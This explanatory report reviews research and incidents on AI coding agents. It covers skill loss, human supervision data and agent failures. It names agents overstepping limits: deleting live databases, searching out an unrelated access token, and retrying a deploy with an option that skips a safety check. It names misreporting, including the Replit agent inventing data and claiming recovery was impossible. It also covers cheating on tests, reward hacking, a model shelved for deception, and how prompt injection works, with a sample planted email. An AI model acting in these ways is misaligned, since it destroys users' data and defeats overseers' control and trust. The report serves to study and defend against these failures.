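The best evidence on skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial by researchers working with Anthropic. In the trial, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library (a set of ready-made code) that helps programs do several things at once. None of them had used it before. All could search the web, but a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

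The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors), which is one of the skills people need to check an agent's code. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think solving those errors taught people how the library works.

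Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions in the first task, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
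| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

People who used the assistant to understand the library learned about as much as those without it. But these groups were tiny, and the 86% score comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions.

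The trial tested a chat assistant for less than an hour, and participants had little reason to remember the library afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user. In the experiment where computer science students built a browser game, those who had used an agent understood their own code less well, which is consistent with that expectation.

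Studies of other skills also suggest that the way people use AI matters. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse after the help was removed. This may be because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programming. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the teams of two elite contests. The study suggests that the elite programmers used AI to support their practice, while others used it to avoid practising.

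Agents can also widen the range of work people take on. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that developers began using unfamiliar programming languages when they adopted Claude Code. Those who had worked in only a few languages took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active developers with broader experience. Some may have adopted the agent because they already planned a project in a new language. The records show that developers published code in a new language, but not whether they could write or check it without the agent.

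### Why many studies miss these costs

Suppose a change takes 120 minutes by hand and 90 with an agent, including review. A study that stops when the task is finished would record a saving of 30 minutes. If the agent's code is harder to follow and adds five minutes to each of the next ten changes, the team loses 50 minutes and ends up 20 minutes worse off. The loss could be smaller if agents make those later changes too. The delays may also fall on other developers, so even a long study of individual developers could miss them.

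By the time a fault appears, it may be impossible to tell whether AI wrote the code. A researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* gives the example of OpenClaw, a project that relies heavily on AI-written code. OpenClaw has more than 300 published security warnings, but only about 20 cases have clear signs of AI, because the developers removed most of the traces. The researcher estimates that AI tools have introduced 400 to 700 vulnerabilities across open-source software, five to ten times as many as his team can detect.

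Lost learning is even harder to see, because a person who understands the code and one who doesn't can submit the same finished work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover huge numbers of people but show only how they use skills they already have. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups.

One trial continued after the first task was finished. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), a second group of developers, working without AI, changed code that others had written with or without it. The trial found no reliable difference in how efficiently they changed the two kinds of code. It tested earlier assistants, so researchers would need to repeat it with agents. To test skill in a similar way, they could randomly assign new employees to work with or without an agent for several months, then ask all of them to find faults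 in unfamiliar code on their own.

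## How much independence do people give agents in practice?

The companies that run agents hold the largest records of how people supervise agents. Anthropic published a detailed analysis of two sets of its records in February 2026. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so they show how long the agent works and who stops it, but almost all of that use is programming. The other set is a sample of tool calls from thousands of customers who build their own agents on Claude, so it covers more kinds of work. However, Anthropic can't link those calls into whole tasks or see whether a person checked the result later.

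Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records, so Claude judged things such as how risky an action was. The data cover one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026.

### How long does an agent work before it stops?

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months, but the longest 0.1% of turns went from lasting at least about 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. These long turns then became somewhat shorter, perhaps because many new users joined and people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

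The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause, and that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner and an agent that gets stuck takes longer. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to how long the tasks take a person, so comparing it with a 45-minute turn doesn't show how much autonomy goes unused.

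OpenAI's data also show a wide gap between typical and heavy users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers use of Codex up to June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during the week studied. Among OpenAI's own workers, who have no usage limits, only 10.7% ran just one agent at a time, and 28.6% had five or more running at once at some point. The median OpenAI worker's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day. For the top 1%, the total was about 71 hours a day or more, because several agents ran at the same time.

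People are also handing over bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task of more than eight hours in a month rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated the hours an experienced person would need for each task. The estimates don't measure whether the agent succeeded or how closely anyone watched it.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. Much of the increase probably comes from removing approval prompts, so it doesn't show that people hand over longer tasks.

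### Why do experienced users interrupt more?

Claude Code users approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

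Anthropic argues that these trends are consistent. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt the agent because they can refuse a bad step before it happens, while users who let the agent run have to stop it when it goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have switched from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked this way from the start.

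Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 by their apparent cause, and these were the most common:

| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
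| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

More interruptions also don't show that people stopped the agent at the right moments. A user who interrupts 9% of turns could catch every mistake if the agent goes wrong in 4% of turns, but would miss at least 11 of every 20 faulty turns if it goes wrong in 20%. Anthropic's data don't include the number of faulty turns, so they can't show how well the monitoring works. Results can also improve while people intervene less. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

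The agent also limits its own autonomy by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that some of these questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong time.

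### Does a 93% approval rate mean that people aren't paying attention?

Users accept 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which warns that people stop paying close attention after many clicks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 50 is harmful, a reviewer who makes no mistakes will approve 98%, almost as many as someone who always clicks "allow". To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which requests were harmful. Anthropic later tested this by planting dangerous commands, and most of the testers approved them.

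Users reject plans much more often than approval prompts. They turn down 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That may well be true, but people also reject plans as a normal part of working out what to do. An approval prompt often concerns one small step in work the user has already requested, so even a careful person would reject fewer prompts than plans.

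People's settings are clearer evidence that many don't want to decide each time whether to let a command run. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some commands run without asking for permission. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything, for example by allowing any Python program. Some may not have realised how much such a rule permits. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off.

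### How do developers say they supervise agents?

Interviews suggest that developers watch agents less than "active monitoring" implies. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed its results, but rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, so there was little to watch. That may not be true of the longer jobs people now delegate.

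The developers also took shortcuts when reviewing the results. They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed its output for signs of trouble and trusted it on subjects they didn't know. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. These shortcuts save time, but an agent can depart from its plan and tests can miss a fault. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects also check less where they are least likely to notice a mistake.

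Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions.

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Take more care when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
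| Would never give access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never give full administrator rights | 56.1% |

In the interviews, people said they also considered whether an action fitted the task, whether they could undo it and whether the agent was working in an isolated environment. Deadlines could override all of this. One developer who had three hours to deliver something said they read none of the code, tested that it worked and released it.

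Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, so software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. This is a problem for tools like the prototype coding agent described in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026), which learns when to ask from a developer's past approvals and refusals. Before building it, the researchers surveyed 21 developers, nearly all with at least eight years' experience. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. The developers' most common worries were subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12).

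How much autonomy an agent gets seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, differences between activities explained 2.1%, and the rest was unexplained. About 53% of developers gave agents high autonomy in testing, and 34% did in planning.

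Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% against 43%), and were still more likely after the researchers accounted for how much they used agents.

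These are self-reports, which can be very inaccurate, as METR's first trial showed. The samples also consist of volunteers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* kept only 203 of 583 submissions and dropped most of the others because people had answered too quickly.

### Do experts get more out of an agent?

People who understand a task get more work from each instruction and succeed more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

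Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, whatever their job. An accountant who can't program but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| | Novices | Users with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | About 5 | About 12 (experts) |
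| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate level, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough. Being a programmer mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else.

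The success rates compare similar tasks, but they don't prove that expertise caused the difference. Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look less expert. Experts may also run more tests, which would produce more evidence of success. Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the results.

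### How risky are the actions?

Most agent actions appear to be low-risk. In Anthropic's February sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Many of the calls were for software work, where people can often test a result before using it.

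The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest. Long coding jobs produce many small, harmless calls, which lowers the share of risky ones, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. The riskier groups of actions included retrieving patients' medical records and putting bug fixes on live websites. Many of the most alarming actions, such as planting code to steal access keys, were probably security tests.

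Some people give agents less autonomy when the stakes are high. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when the agent works on live systems, but Anthropic chose which customers to feature. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found the opposite pattern among 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey.

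## What do agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them?

Most agent actions are harmless, but some do damage even when nobody has tampered with the agent. Besides instructions planted by an attacker, Anthropic's post on auto mode lists three reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: honest mistakes, overeager behaviour and a model pursuing a goal of its own. In tests, many agents have also cheated by passing the check on their work without doing what the user wanted. It helps to tell these causes apart because a clearer request can prevent a misunderstanding but may not stop an agent from cheating.

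### Four causes

An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what its action will affect. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked through the running jobs, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague. Such mistakes are well documented, but telling them apart from overeager actions often requires a full record of the session.

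An overeager action is meant to help the user but goes beyond what they authorised. Another user in Anthropic's log asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent deleted every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Other agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database. When a safety check stopped one agent from deploying a program, the agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

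Overeager actions are the best documented of the four in everyday work. Anthropic collected 52 real examples from its employees' sessions to test its classifier. But overeager actions overlap with honest mistakes. Anthropic counts the deleted branches as overeager behaviour, for example, but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction.

Cheating by agents in tests is well documented. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes security exercises in which an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text as proof. Some agents instead searched the internet for published solutions and got the text without showing that they could do the exercise.

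There is much less evidence of agents pursuing goals that nobody set. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. The closest public case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which was not part of the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part. The agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so this was an extreme form of cheating. But some of them, without being asked, risked failing their own task to gather information for the group.

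### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building a web app with the agent on Replit, a platform for making software. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he built everything on Replit, including the database, so the agent that wrote the code could also change the live data.

Lemkin then told the agent to freeze the code, which meant making no more changes. The agent deleted the live database anyway. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database* reports that the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin says the agent then invented reports and user data and told him recovery was impossible.

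Replit recovered the data. The Stack points out that the company's introductory guide already described a rollback, which returns a whole project, including its database, to an earlier state. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it said a rollback was impossible. Nobody appears to dispute the deletion, but the public account rests largely on his posts and screenshots.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of why it deleted the data. A language model generates such an explanation afterwards from the conversation so far, including the user's complaint, and the explanation can be convincing but inaccurate. The agent stated its incorrect claim about recovery just as confidently.

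### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing. It found that a login credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. For that it needed an access token, which works like a password for programs, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it gave full access to the account. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone, along with the backups on the same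 volume.

This case combines two of the causes. The agent was overeager, since nobody had asked it to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which would be an honest mistake. That explanation fits the facts but has the same weakness as the one Lemkin received.

Cursor's standing instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane argues that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the systems an agent can reach must enforce the limits. Lemkin's code freeze was also only an instruction and left the agent's access unchanged. A user watching the screen could not have done much in nine seconds either.

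Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. It agrees with Crane about what the agent did but disagrees about how Railway's product works.

| | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Access token | Every token has full access | Narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear |
| Backups | On the same volume, so they went with it | They looked lost, but Railway also keeps copies at another site |
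| Safeguards against deletion | No request for confirmation | Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not |

When Crane wrote his post, he had restored a three-month-old backup and nobody knew whether the data could be saved. By 27 April Railway had recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the route the agent used. Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. His reasoning holds for the size of the loss, since a narrower token or a delay would have prevented most of the harm, but the agent still went looking for a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

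### Amazon, December 2025

The third incident is the most disputed. Four people told the Financial Times that Amazon engineers had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

Amazon blames user error. It says someone had set up a role with the wrong access rights, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The fault affected one service in one of 39 regions. The service shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. The company now requires a second person to review access to live systems. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools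 a coincidence.

These accounts are compatible on the main point, because overly broad access rights do harm only when someone or something uses them, and here an agent apparently did. Amazon may be right that a person with the same rights could have caused the same outage, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell whether an engineer would have chosen to delete the whole environment.

Several employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon agent had caused a second incident, and a senior employee spoke of "at least two production outages". Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting its cloud business is entirely false.

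### What incident reports can and can't show

One well-documented incident report is enough to show that a failure is possible and how it unfolds. The PocketOS incident, for example, shows that an agent may search for credentials outside its task, so companies shouldn't leave powerful credentials where agents can find them.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports from public posts. An AI model sorted the reports by type and severity, and a report can belong to several types. Nobody has verified the events. The reports can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many similar tasks went well or how many failures went unreported.

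| Label | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeager behaviour | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Unauthorised access | 6.6% |
| Cheating ("reward hacking") | 6.0% |
| Severe harm, irreversible or critical | 3.4% |
| Negligible harm | 40.7% |

Overeager behaviour appears about seven times as often as cheating, but that may only be because a missing file is easier to notice than cheating in a program that passes its tests. The 3.4% figure for severe harm is a share of complaints, not of all delegated tasks. By contrast, Anthropic's finding that 0.8% of tool calls looked irreversible covers harmless actions too, but doesn't show which actions were mistakes.

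Incidents collected by researchers are more reliable individually, but they are no better for estimating rates. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. METR found 18 of its incidents in its own tests and left out many other cheating attempts from those tests, so the counts reflect what it chose to include.

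### How often do agents cheat?

To measure how often agents do something wrong, a test must count every run, including those where nothing goes wrong. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of AI safety tests from December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant.

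| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models with freely downloadable weights | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. For Opus 5.5, plausible values range from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance, so the choice of model matters. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

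Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. That is closer to an overeager action or an honest mistake than to gaming a test, so the cheating rates include more than attempts to game the test.

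Cheating rates also vary widely between tests. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 security exercises and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found it in 0.3% of the records for a similar benchmark. The gap is partly due to the first figure being a share of successful runs and the second a share of all records, but the tasks, models and detection methods may also differ. No single rate therefore describes how often AI agents cheat, and they could cheat less in everyday use than in tests that offer an easy shortcut.

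Cheating also makes agents look more productive than they are. In Kouremetis's experiment, agents passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Someone who used the pass rate as the probability of success in the break-even formula would overestimate that probability by more than half.

Telling agents not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. With the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, Kouremetis's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still cheated on exercises they passed, and four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them.

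Asking agents afterwards doesn't reliably reveal cheating either. The UK government's AI Security Institute used an automatic monitor to look for actions that broke a test's rules or went outside its scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, and that when testers asked about it, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

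### How training can teach an agent to cheat

AI companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want. Suppose an agent asked to fix a bug passes the tests 40% of the time when it honestly tries to fix the code, and 90% of the time when it rewrites the tests. If the program scores only the test results, training will favour rewriting the tests.

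The same pressure may contribute to overeager actions. If nobody is there to answer questions, an agent gets no credit for stopping to ask one, but it may get full credit for finding a way around the obstacle.

Models that learn to cheat on training tasks can also misbehave in other situations. Faisal reports on Anthropic research from August 2026 in which such models later showed more serious misalignment. Removing ways to cheat from training tasks could therefore make agents safer in other situations.

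Agents can also pick up cheating from one another while they work, with no further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

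Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat even after an AI reviewer had turned it down. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. People who run several agents on a shared project may therefore need to remove a bad solution from the agents' shared record as well as refuse to merge it.

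### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was withheld because it showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and would go beyond the user's request without checking back. OpenAI had earlier described the model as state of the art in areas including software engineering and computer use.

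The decision is good evidence that being more capable doesn't by itself rid a model of these problems, and that a developer can find them before release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed everything it found in the earlier model, because Gray Swan's scenarios may not cover the same behaviour.

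### Who pays for the damage?

Lemkin bore the loss at Replit himself, but much of the harm at PocketOS fell on people who had not chosen to use an agent. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. He also contacted lawyers. Railway recovered the data, but only after the firms and their customers had been through this disruption.

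The person who decides how closely to supervise an agent may ignore losses that fall on others, and so may the companies that build the agent and the systems it can reach. If they do, they will tend to take more risk than if they bore the whole loss.

The SAFE AI Act, a US bill that is still a discussion draft as of early December 2026, would shift some of that cost. It would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer. The rental firms look like third parties, but PocketOS may not be one because it chose to use the agent. A court would also have to divide the blame in such a case among Anthropic, which made the model; Cursor, which built the agent around it; Railway, which carried out the deletion without a delay; and PocketOS, which left the token in a file.

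## How can an attacker turn an agent against its user?

An attacker can turn an agent against its user through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent then obeys. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has access to the user's accounts and files. In published tests, the attack success rate, or the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, ranges from 0% to 98%, mostly because the tests differed in the models used, how hard the attackers tried and what counted as success.

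### An email that gives orders

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message is from a stranger and asks any assistant reading it to end its summary with a line about pineapples. If the assistant complies, the stranger has controlled it. This example is harmless, but an attacker could ask the assistant for the user's private messages in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, since they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

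The weakness comes from the agent loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, write what the model receives at step t as

h_t = {x, o₁, a₁, …, o_t}

where x is the user's request, each o is something the agent has read and each a is an action it has taken. The model chooses its next action from this whole history. Nothing in the loop guarantees that it will treat x as an order and the rest as mere information.

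Ordinary software can separate instructions from data with fixed rules, so a well-written program stores a customer's comment without running it as a command. Developers of language models can label the parts that come from the user and train the model to give them priority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey a stranger. The model can't ignore all instructions in what it reads, because its task often requires following some of them. A user who asks a coding agent to fix the problem in a bug report wants it to act on what the report says. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

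The planted material can also be an image. In a small test, Wang and colleagues changed only the picture of a 15-can pack of Diet Pepsi, adding false promotional claims. The share of runs in which a shopping agent chose that pack rose from 10% to 77%, or to 23% when the page also showed a low rating. Injections can also come from the agent's own model instead of an outsider. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI report that some of its models in training had written prompt injections against themselves in the summaries that condense the older text of a long task.

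### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An agent can leak secrets if it has access to private data, reads content that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The email assistant meets all three conditions. If it could read only public newsletters, it would have no secrets to leak. If it could read only the user's own notes, the attacker would have nowhere to plant instructions. If it could neither send messages nor connect to anything outside, it could not pass the secrets to the attacker.

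Many coding agents have the same combination because they work in folders that may contain access keys, read strangers' code and documentation, and can connect to the internet. Turning off email would not be enough to stop an agent from revealing information, because it can also do so in a public comment or a request to a website.

An attacker can cause damage through an agent that has no secrets to steal and can't send anything out. If the agent can delete files, spend money or approve changes, it is at risk as soon as it reads untrusted content.

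### The contest of 464 attackers

A large public contest on Gray Swan's platform tested how well agents resist such attacks. AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes helped organise it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

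The contest had 41 scenarios. The agent used tools for work such as shopping, health care or finance in 18, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. Participants wrote one piece of what the agent would read during an ordinary task. For example, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary.

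In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it, giving no sign of it in the final reply to the user. A program checked the agent's actions, and an AI judge scored the reply. Seven scenarios counted only the action. Requiring concealment lowers the success rate, but the attacks that meet this requirement are ones that a user who reads only the reply would miss.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Across all models, the rate was 4.8% against agents using tools, 3.1% against those operating a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

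These rates count every attempt, including drafts that participants abandoned. Participants asked for a verdict on only 67,634 attempts, usually the promising ones, and 12.8% of those succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts. The average also doesn't show in how many scenarios a model is vulnerable. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

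Attackers can often reuse a successful attack on other models. When the researchers replayed a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attack texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as the risk in everyday use. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers usually lack. But they had only one text and one turn to succeed, while a real attacker might contact an agent repeatedly.

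### Why a 0.5% success rate can still matter

An attacker who fails can try again, and an agent that handles email or web pages may read thousands of outside texts a day. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5% and n at 200, this comes to about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. A model that detects one version of an attack will probably detect a slightly reworded one too, and some tasks give an attacker far fewer opportunities than others. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have succeeded at least once in 98% of cases, but even 200 attempts brought the figure to only 78.6%.

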